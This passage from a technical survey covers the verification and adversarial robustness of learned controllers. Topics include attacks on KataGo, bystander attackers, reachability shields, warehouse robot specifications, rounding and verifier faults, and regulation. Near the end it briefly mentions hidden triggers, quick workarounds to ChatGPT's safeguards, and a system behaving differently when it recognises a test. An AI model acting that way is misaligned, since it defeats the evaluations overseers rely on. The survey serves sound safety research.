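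Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In their threat model, the attacker can train against a frozen copy of the victim and query its network on any position, but cannot read its weights. KataGo looks ahead before each move, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. About 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

KataGo's developer had already tried one defence, which was to start a small share of the training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The resulting program held off the original attacker, but new ones succeeded:

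- A "gift" attacker won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, after training with 6 per cent of the victim's computation. It lures KataGo into giving away two stones in the expectation of capturing one back. A rule against repeating a board position then forbids the recapture.
- A new cyclic attacker won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits, even though the developer had added examples of the gift attack and a newer cyclic attack to the training.

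For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then training the victim against it. The final victim beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the victim, won 81 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. The third defence replaced the network's architecture with a vision transformer, but cyclic attacks beat that too.

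If colours are assigned at random and games cannot end in a draw, the value of Go is 50 per cent by symmetry. The gift attack therefore shows that its victim's exploitability is at least 41 percentage points. The program's average strength gave little indication of this weakness, because the program had practised against copies of itself, which rarely played the moves that expose it.

Tseng and colleagues also propose measuring robustness by the computation needed to train a successful attacker. A specification could use this measure where proof is infeasible, but the measured amount is only an upper bound on the computation needed, since someone may find an attack that requires less.

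### Unfamiliar partners, missing actions and bystanders

Self-play causes a different problem in cooperative tasks. Two copies of a policy share a reward, so each learns to avoid situations that the other handles badly, and those weaknesses remain. The policy may then fail with a partner who behaves differently.

Training with a worst-case partner doesn't fix this. Suppose two robots carry a table and each picks one of two doors. They score 1 if the doors match and 0 if they don't, but either robot can drop the table for a score of −1. A partner trained to minimise the score always drops the table, and the other robot learns nothing useful. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) call this self-sabotage in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*. They restrict the worst-case partner to policies that would be a best response to at least one possible teammate. Dropping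 the table is never a best response, but choosing either door can be. The robot then learns to pick each door half the time, which guarantees an average score of 0.5 with any such partner.

In this threat model, the other agent falls between a fully hostile opponent and a familiar teammate. Lauffer and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones in several cooperative games. Their evidence comes from training and testing, and they give no proof that covers every rational partner.

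*When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) studies another kind of attacker, which removes some of the victim's legal actions before the victim chooses. The attacker can do this only at a limited number of decision points and must always leave at least one action. The victim does not know that the attacker exists. In the largest poker game tested, where the victim has 5,531 decision situations, its average result per hand fell from −0.09 to −0.63 when actions disappeared at random, and to −3.00 when a trained attacker removed them. The victims continued to train with actions missing but did not recover.

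An attacker can also defeat the policy in the running example by removing actions in a narrow range of states. Suppose the attacker can switch off the motor only while x is between 0.50 and 0.52. If x starts at 0.8, it falls to 0.52, is pushed back out whenever it enters this range, and never reaches 0.

No policy could cross that strip without an outside push, so the loss does not come from a badly chosen policy. Kujur likewise notes that removing actions changes the game itself. Part of the damage in poker is therefore a drop in the game's value, which better training could not reverse. The threat model also gives the attacker unusual power, though an attacker who saw only public information still did much more damage than removing actions at random.

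An attacker may not need to take part in the victim's task. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that share a simulated world with the victims. The bystanders see only part of the scene and cannot alter the environment directly, and their reward rises when the victims suffer damage or delay. They cut the victims' success rate by 87 to 96 per cent on four StarCraft II maps, by 80 per cent in highway driving and by 40 per cent at an intersection. A specification that covers only declared opponents would leave such attackers out of Ω.

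### Solving the game with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Training an attacker can show that a policy is unsafe, but proving safety against every opponent requires solving the game or finding a certificate for it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability solves the game for continuous-time systems. It extends reachable sets to a differential game, in which both players act at every moment.

Let ℓ(x) be the distance to danger, which is 1 − |x| in the running example. Let V(x, τ) be the smallest distance that will occur over the next τ units of time if the controller tries to keep it large and the opponent tries to make it small. Then V(x, 0) = ℓ(x), and

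∂V/∂τ = min{0, max over u of min over d of ∇V · f(x, u, d)}.

The inner expression is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise V against the opponent's best reply. If this rate is negative, danger gets closer as the horizon grows. The outer minimum with 0 preserves the closest approach, so a later recovery cannot erase an earlier collision. V often has kinks where the ordinary derivative does not exist, so the equation needs a generalised kind of solution.

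In the running example, V is 1 − |x| for |x| ≤ 1 − D, since the controller can bring those states inwards. Further out it is

V = D − (|x| − 1 + D)e^τ.

The state is safe for the next τ units of time if V is positive, which means |x| < 1 − D + De^(−τ). At D = 0.6, the limit on |x| is 0.62 for one unit of time, 0.43 for three and 0.4 for an unlimited time. The solution also gives the best action. For positive x, V falls as x rises, so the controller should push down with full force, as the switching policy does.

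This solution can serve as a shield that overrides a learned policy's unsafe actions and otherwise lets the policy run. At D = 0.6, suppose the two-neuron policy acts while |x| is below 0.3, and the shield applies full inward force everywhere else. The combination stays safe from every start with |x| below 0.4, although the two-neuron policy alone loses from every start.

The main limit is the number of state variables. A computer usually stores V on a grid. With 100 values per variable and 8 bytes per point, three variables take 8 megabytes and six take 8 terabytes. Two aircraft flying level at constant speeds need three variables (their relative position and heading), and a third aircraft brings the total to six. A neural network can represent V without a grid, but a proof then requires a separate bound on the network's errors.

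### Games with chance, perception and coalitions

Many games also involve chance. In a stochastic game, the current state and the players' actions determine the probabilities of the next state. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) calls a controller's strategy winning at level λ if it meets the requirement with probability at least λ against every opponent strategy.

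Supermartingale certificates extend to this setting if the expected decrease holds for every action the opponent might take. In the earlier coin example, V = x²/0.09 guaranteed that the loop reaches its goal safely with probability 8/9. If an opponent who sees x, but not the next toss, can push with a force of up to 0.02, V still falls by at least 0.01 per step on average everywhere outside the goal, so the 8/9 guarantee still holds. If the force can reach 0.05, the condition fails at the edge of the goal and this certificate no longer proves anything.

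Baier and colleagues divide longer tasks into two requirements. The controller must stay in a safe region with probability at least λ, and while it stays there it must complete the task with probability 1. Their certificates describe a set of permitted choices instead of one fixed strategy, so a robot can adapt as it runs and keep the guarantee. Their implementation is a proof of concept for games with finitely many states. They report that the tool PRISM-games handles safety and reachability in stochastic games, but not the general class of repeating requirements.

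Neural perception makes such games harder because the controller acts on a network's output instead of the true state. Suppose a camera network reports x = 0 whenever x is really between 0.50 and 0.52. The controller then applies no force there, and the state gets stuck as it did when an attacker switched off the motor. A verifier must work out which true states produce each reading. For a ReLU classifier, these sets consist of finitely many pieces with flat sides, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly with network size.

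Strategic logics describe what a group of agents can bring about. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in A have strategies that ensure ψ whatever everyone else does. The freezing robot problem takes two lines:

- ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ □(no collision) is true if the car can always stop in time and nobody runs into a stationary car.
- ⟨⟨car⟩⟩ ◇(car across) is false if pedestrians can stand in the way forever.

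With the pedestrians included in the group, ⟨⟨car, pedestrians⟩⟩ ◇(car across) becomes true, so the car's progress depends on their cooperation.

A variant called NatATL allows only strategies that are short lists of rules, such as "if the battery is low, dock; otherwise deliver". Checking one list is fairly easy, but the number of lists grows exponentially with the permitted length. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a strategy and accepts it only if a model checker proves that it works. The method gave the right outcome in 92 per cent of test cases, and handled systems with up to 50 states and groups of 11 agents. An accepted strategy is certain to work in the model of the system, but a failed search does not prove that no strategy exists.

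### Why safe pairs can make an unsafe group

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, distinguish local properties, which depend on only one robot's state, from global properties, which depend on the joint state of the group. Speed limits and avoiding fixed obstacles are local, while keeping robots apart and keeping their radio network connected are global.

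Local checks may not be enough to verify properties such as connectivity. If four robots split into two distant pairs, every robot still has a neighbour within radio range, but the network is no longer connected.

A group of robots is free of collisions exactly when every pair is, but a policy that keeps any two robots apart when they are alone may fail when a third arrives. Consider three robots in a narrow corridor, where neighbours must stay at least 1 metre apart. The outer two drive towards the middle one at 1 metre per second without reacting to it. The middle robot can move at the same speed, so it could retreat from either one alone, but it cannot retreat from both. If each gap starts at 2 metres, at least one shrinks to 1 metre within one second, and the robots then violate the limit.

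Barrier functions reveal the conflict before the collision. For each gap g, let B = 1 − g, and require dB/dt ≤ −B. If the middle robot's velocity is u, counted positive to the right, the two conditions are:

- u ≥ 2 − g for the gap on its left;
- u ≤ g − 2 for the gap on its right.

When both gaps are 2 metres, only the velocity u = 0 satisfies both conditions. When both are 1.9 metres, the robot would need a velocity of at least 0.1 and at most −0.1, which is impossible. Each barrier is valid for its own pair, but proving the group safe also requires showing that there is always an action that satisfies every condition at once.

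That proof is possible if the robots cooperate. If all three follow the same rule and can stop instantly, stopping satisfies every condition as long as no gap is below 1 metre. The robots may then block each other forever, so guaranteeing progress requires a further rule, such as an agreed order of passage. For heavy robots that need room to brake, the barrier must also include speed.

Sharing the work between robots avoids one huge calculation. Ten robots with four state variables each have 40 joint variables, whereas each of their 45 pairs has only eight. But this requires an assumption about every other robot, and delays can make that assumption false. If two robots approach each other at a combined 2 metres per second and use positions that are half a second old, they need an extra metre between them. Garg and colleagues list communication errors and changing sets of neighbours among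 the open problems for verification. They report that shielding guarantees safety in both theory and practice, but only where the dynamics are known, and that learned certificates guarantee it only in theory.

### How much a failed attack proves

A successful attack shows that a policy is exploitable, but a failed one may only mean that the attacker trained badly. This happened in the nine-round Go experiment, where the attackers from rounds five, six and eight did relatively poorly against the victims they trained on, making those victims look more robust. The final attacker then beat every victim in the series, even when the victims searched deeply.

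Proofs avoid this problem, but so far they cover much smaller systems. Grid solutions of differential games handle only a few state variables, and Aruta and colleagues certify strategies for models with at most 50 states. In these studies, all the evidence about policies that play Go or StarCraft, or drive in simulated traffic, comes from trained attackers. A report on such a policy should therefore give the attacker's permitted actions, access to the victim and training budget, along with the success rate of the best attack.

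## Assembling the specification and judging a certificate

A machine that works near people needs several of these properties at once. An engineer can skip a proof if the property follows from one that is already proved, but most of the properties are independent.

### Which properties follow from which

| If a closed loop has | does it also have | Answer | Reason or separating example |
|---|---|---|---|
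| Global stability | Local stability | Yes | A region of attraction that fills the state space contains a neighbourhood of the equilibrium |
| Local stability | Global stability | No | The two-neuron loop diverges from x = 1.2 |
| Global stability | Safety | No | The linear loop that starts at (0, 1) hits the wall at 3 |
| Safety | Stability | No | A trajectory can circle the origin forever without reaching the wall |
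| Safety | Task completion | No | A robot that never moves |
| Reach-avoid | Safety after arrival | No | A robot docks, then rolls back into the aisle |
| Input-to-state stability | Global stability | Yes | Set the disturbance to zero |
| Global stability | Input-to-state stability | No | dx/dt = −x/(1 + x²) diverges under a steady push of 0.6 |
| Safety forever without noise | Safety forever under white noise | No | The two-neuron loop eventually escapes, even from 0 |
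| Safety under every sequence of bounded pushes | Safety against an opponent with the same force | Yes | Whatever the opponent does is one of those sequences |
| Task completion by every robot | A limit on the share in one place | No | The fleet that starts in the depot is all on the bridge one step later |
| A limit on the share that is stuck | Protection for each robot | No | The same robots can stay stuck forever |
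| Safety of every pair | Safety of the group | No | Three robots in a narrow corridor |
| A low failure rate in tests | A low failure rate in use | No | Tests without ice, journeys with ice |

Many of these differences come from what follows the words "for every" in the guarantee:

| Guarantee | Starts | Disturbances | Distributions | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local stability | Some ball of unknown radius | None | None | None |
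| Certified region of attraction | Every state in a named set | None | None | None |
| Robust invariance | Every state in a named set | Every push up to D | None | None |
| Supermartingale certificate | Every state in a named set | Random | One noise distribution | None |
| Distributionally robust failure rate | Random | Random | Every distribution within a radius | None |
| Strategic property | Every state in a named set | As stated | As stated | Every policy in Ω |

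Enlarging any of these sets makes the guarantee stronger. For example, a proof for pushes up to 0.4 also covers pushes up to 0.2.

The order of the quantifiers also matters, because "one policy succeeds against every opponent" is a stronger claim than "for every opponent, some policy succeeds". In the earlier game between a courier robot and a blocker, only the weaker claim is true.

### A specification for a warehouse

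Suppose that 200 robots carry goods through aisles where people also walk. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

The most important clause requires a robot to be at rest before anyone can touch it. Let the robot drive at speed v and brake at b, and let people walk at up to w in any direction. The robot takes v/b to stop. In that time it travels v²/(2b), and a person can walk wv/b towards it, so the gap must be at least

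S(v) = v²/(2b) + wv/b.

While the robot brakes, S falls at the rate v + w, the fastest rate at which the gap can close. So if the gap is at least S when braking begins, it stays at least S until the robot stops. A reaction time T adds (v + w)T to the distance. With b = 2 m/s², w = 1.6 m/s and T = 0.2 s, the robot needs 0.88 metres at 0.5 m/s, 1.57 metres at 1 m/s and 3.32 metres at 2 m/s.

| Clause and property | Model | Starting set | Horizon and threshold | Verification | If the answer is "unknown" |
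|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separation (safety against any movement by people): the robot is at rest before a person can touch it | Braking of at least 2 m/s² within 0.2 s; people walk at up to 1.6 m/s | Every speed up to 2 m/s with at least the required gap | Unlimited; no exceptions | Barrier function, with a network verifier checking the policy's actions | A fixed braking rule overrides the policy |
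| 2. Fire exits (reach-avoid): a robot in an exit zone leaves it without breaking clause 1 | As clause 1, plus the floor plan; nobody comes in through the exit | Every state from which the rules allow entry | 10 seconds; no exceptions | Reachable sets | Routes avoid the zone |
| 3. Tracking (region of attraction under disturbances): the robot returns to within 5 cm of its path | Wheel slip up to 10%; loads up to 300 kg | Offsets up to 40 cm, heading errors up to 15° | 3 seconds; no exceptions | Lyapunov function and bound propagation | Engineers lower the top speed and verify again |
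| 4. Delivery (probabilistic reach-avoid): the robot reaches its bay without breaking clauses 1 to 3 | Traffic simulated from recordings made after staff have had a month with the robots | Orders drawn from the last month | 5 minutes; at least 95% succeed | 1,000 simulated runs with at most 35 failures | A dispatcher assigns a fixed route |
| 5. Crowding (distributional): at most 10% of the fleet is in the packing aisle | 200 robots with measured probabilities of moving between areas | Every distribution with at most 5% in the aisle | One shift; at most a 1% chance of a violation | Certificate for the expected shares, plus a margin for random fluctuation | A gate admits robots only while fewer than 20 are inside |
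| 6. Detection (perception): the sensors report every person within 4 metres | Lighting, dust and clothing found on the site | Encounters drawn from site recordings | One encounter; at most 1 miss in 100,000 | Tests, repeated after any change to sensors or lighting | Robots stay out of aisles while people are in them |
| 7. Grip (an assumption of clause 1): the floor allows braking of at least 2 m/s² | None | The whole floor | Continuous; no exceptions | Run-time monitor | Robots slow down |

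The recordings for clause 4 have to come from staff who have already adapted to the robots. Clause 1 depends on how fast the staff move but not on their habits. A robot driving at 2 m/s needs a gap of at least 6.2 metres to stop before someone running towards it at 4 m/s can reach it.

Testing clause 6 to 95 per cent confidence requires about 300,000 encounters without a miss by the sensors. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a shortcut from safety engineering: if two redundant components each fail at most once in n cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. Two detectors that each miss one person in 1,000 would then both miss only one in a million. Testing each detector alone cannot establish that their failures are independent. For example, dust that blinds a camera may also blind a laser scanner.

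### When two clauses conflict

Suppose people start leaving through a fire exit while a robot is in front of it. Clause 2 requires the robot to leave within 10 seconds, but clause 1 forbids it to move while people are this close, so the specification must rank the clauses. Putting clause 2 first would send the robot through a crowd. If clause 1 comes first, the robot stands still, sounds an alarm and leaves when a gap opens.

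Because clause 1 takes priority, the robot may partly block the exit. A rule for entering the zone should make this conflict rare. Suppose the zone is 4 metres long and the robot crosses it at 1 m/s. In those 4 seconds a person can walk 6.4 metres, and the robot still needs a gap of 1.57 metres at the end. If nobody is within 12 metres when the robot enters (4 + 6.4 + 1.57, rounded up), it can always cross without stopping. Someone who comes in through the exit breaks the assumption in clause 2, and the robot then follows the order of priority.

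### What to check while the machine runs

Clause 7 is better monitored than proved, because nobody can prove in advance that oil won't be spilled. Robots brake many times an hour and can record how quickly they slow down. If deceleration in one area falls to 1 m/s², robots there must travel at 1.24 m/s instead of 2 m/s to be able to stop within the same 3.32 metres.

An alarm set at 2.5 m/s² detects gradual wear before the assumption fails, but it can't warn the first robot to brake on a new spill. Someone has to report the spill, or a camera has to detect it.

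A monitor can also check the policy's actions. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) places a supervisor between an unverified controller and the machine. The supervisor passes on each action that follows its safety rules. Otherwise it uses an action from a second controller, the safety advisor, which maximises the probability of meeting the specification. The method gives a formal bound on that probability for systems with noise. The bound does not depend on how the first controller was trained, because the proof concerns only the supervisor and the advisor.

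An older design, the Simplex architecture, switches to a simple verified controller when the state reaches the edge of a region certified by a Lyapunov function. Zhong and colleagues point out that these regions are usually very conservative, so the backup takes over more often than necessary. Later designs use reachable sets to enlarge the region, but their backup controllers keep the system safe and no longer finish its task. In the warehouse, frequent switching would show up as missed deliveries under clause 4.

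Computation is also a limit. The advisor comes from a finite approximation of the system, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Zhong and colleagues reduce it by designing the advisor on a simpler model with fewer variables. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have so far demonstrated shields for reinforcement learning mainly on small problems with discrete states.

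### Rounding errors

Most proofs describe a network that calculates with real numbers. A computer rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations and the number of digits it stores. Suppose a programmer writes the running example's controller as

u = −2(x + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴), limited to the range from −1 to 1.

In exact arithmetic, this is the original controller. But a computer that evaluates the bracket from left to right in single precision, which stores about seven digits, gets exactly 0 whenever x is between 0 and 1. The motor then stays off, and the state grows from every positive start. In double precision, which stores about sixteen digits, the controller works.

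In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) documented such failures in real software. They studied image classifiers that the verifier MIPVerify had certified as robust to small changes in certain images, and found changes within the permitted range that altered the running network's answer. They proposed accounting for rounding in both the verifier and the deployed network, or using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

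A certificate must account for rounding in the deployed network as well as in the verifier. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish bounds on the ideal network from bounds on the deployed one, which may add the same numbers in a different order on different hardware or from one run to the next. They built networks that behave differently in some computing environments, and every verifier they tested gave bounds that the deployed networks violated. They suggest fixed-point arithmetic as one possible remedy, because its rounding errors have known limits.

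Szász and colleagues designed their networks to mislead verifiers, and ordinary networks with moderate weights are less vulnerable to rounding errors. In the earlier branch-and-bound example, the box closest to failing passed with a bound of −0.0003. For numbers near 1, single precision introduces an error of less than 10⁻⁷ per operation, so a few dozen operations could not change that result. The proof is much less reliable if the margin is close to zero, the weights are very large or the network comes from an untrusted supplier.

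Some verifiers analyse the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight of them on 912 tasks. In their basic settings, ESBMC solved 162 tasks, all correctly, and ran out of time or memory on the other 750, while PeSCo returned 10 false proofs. PeSCo returned 27 false proofs when it used models of one library's mathematical functions.

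### Faults in the verifiers

A verifier can contain bugs. When only one tool reports a property as verified and nobody can find a counterexample, it is hard to tell whether the result is right. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *SoundnessBench* by training 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples that standard searches miss. A tool that reports one of these cases as verified must be wrong.

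Three well-known tools made this mistake: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. In the first two, the fault came from a shared library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of an image with its average. The library treated every such window as if it moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when the window moved by a different distance. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the developers, who fixed the fault, and both tools adopted the correction. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an external solver.

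Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they use the same library. The fully connected networks in the earlier stability benchmark have no pooling layers, so this fault would not have affected them.

The annual verification competition has also become stricter. A correct result earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. In 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN had one incorrect result, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, a new tool, had 955. These counts include missing and invalid counterexamples, so they do not show how many false proofs each tool produced. Agate's developer reports a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

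To allow for rounding, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool keeps its points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof.

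A better safeguard is for the verifier to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Counterexamples are easy to check by running the network, but proofs can be very long. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version of Marabou that records its proof as a tree of cases, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports a method that removes unnecessary facts from proofs. The method cut proof size by 37 to 82 per cent and checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but added 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time.

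Four of the nine rows in the table from the branch-and-bound example can be removed, because their bounds failed and led only to further splits. A checker needs only the five boxes that passed, and must confirm that each bound is correct and that the boxes together cover the interval.

Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. Such proofs would protect against faults in the search, but a checker can still accept a correct proof of an irrelevant property.

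### A correct proof of the wrong thing

Clause 3 covers heading errors up to 15 degrees, or 0.26 radians. If an engineer enters 0.26 but the network reads degrees, the verifier checks a range 57 times too narrow. The result "verified" is then correct for that range but covers only a small part of the range the clause requires. A contradictory starting set is worse because it contains no states to check, so every policy passes. This would happen if a typing error required the gap to be both above 4 metres and below 3.

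A useful test is to run the verifier on a policy that should fail, such as one that never brakes. If the verifier still returns "verified", something is wrong with the property or the tool. Engineers can also compare the certified set with the states that robots actually visit.

Leaving perception out of a proof creates another gap. Clause 1 concerns the true distance to a person, but the policy receives only sensor readings. If someone steps out from behind a pallet 1.5 metres ahead of a robot driving at 2 m/s, the robot does not have the 3.32 metres it needs. The system then starts outside the certified set, even though the proof contains no error. The specification must also limit speed near blind corners.

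To include a camera in the proof, one can replace it with a second network that generates images. Ladner and colleagues include such a benchmark for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. The combined network has only four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. This makes verification practical, but the result covers only the images that the generator can produce, which may not include a wet taxiway at sunset, for example.

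A policy can also meet several clauses by doing nothing. A fleet that never leaves its charging docks meets clauses 1, 2 and 5, and only clause 4 rules it out. A less obvious case is a policy whose braking override is active most of the time. Engineers should therefore record how often the override acts, along with the delivery rate.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of safety-critical AI should have to show that their systems are safe, and that tests alone cannot show this. Testers may miss a failure, and someone may have hidden one behind a trigger that is computationally hard to detect. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A system that can recognise a test might also behave differently during it.

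They compare the situation with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but with better theory the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison supports the use of theory more clearly than the use of formal proof. Bridge engineers also rely on safety factors, inspections and tests of materials, and the loads on a bridge are easier to describe than people's behaviour.

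The main objection is that a proof shows a system is safe only if the world model includes everything that could cause harm, and sceptics doubt that anyone can write such a model for a street, a home or a conversation. The rounding cases support their doubt, because they show that a deployed program can differ from the network's formula even when that formula is completely known, and there is no formula for how a pedestrian behaves. On this view, a certificate may increase the risk by leading people to trust a machine outside the conditions that the proof covers.

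One reply is that a model does not have to predict everything. Clause 1 assumes only a maximum speed for people, so it covers every route they could take at that speed. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise ask for models that err on the side of including too much. The drawback is that such models make the robot more cautious. If the model allowed for people running at 4 m/s, a robot that can rely on only 3.32 metres would have to drive at about 1 m/s, roughly half its normal top speed.

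They also accept weaker guarantees where a proof is infeasible. A guarantee may use several world models instead of one, or give an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm that becomes more accurate with more computation. This lets the approach apply more widely, but an estimate is still no more reliable than the models used to produce it.

Another reply is that tests also depend on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a record of a million safe miles may no longer apply if drivers become more aggressive around automated cars. A proof's assumptions are at least written down, so engineers can monitor them, as in clause 7, although this doesn't cover assumptions that nobody thought to include.

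The sceptics' case is therefore strongest where nobody can list the ways harm could occur. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" and "causation" are hard to formalise in general. The sceptics' case is weaker for a robot on a closed site, where a few measurable limits on speed, braking and sensing cover much of the danger. Even there, the proof of clause 1 is worth little without the tests for clause 6.

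### What aviation and road authorities ask for

Authorities generally ask for evidence from several methods rather than a single proof. In the competition report by Ladner and colleagues, Collins Aerospace explains that learned components in safety-critical aircraft functions need high-assurance design and verification methods to gain approval. The company's benchmark uses networks that predict how long an aircraft component will last. One property requires the prediction to remain stable when some inputs change by 5 to 40 per cent. Collins also published a report on formal methods with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in 2023.

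In its March 2024 guidance, EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and verify both the trained model and its implementation. The guidance covers supervised and unsupervised learning with weights fixed before approval, but not yet reinforcement learning, which produces many of the policies discussed here. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also separates systems that are fixed after training from those that keep learning in service.

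The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated road vehicles require manufacturers to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, operate a safety management system and report on the vehicle's performance in service. Authorities assess the manufacturer's safety evidence and test the vehicle. The rules give 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative target. A manufacturer relying on testing alone would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that the vehicle meets this target.
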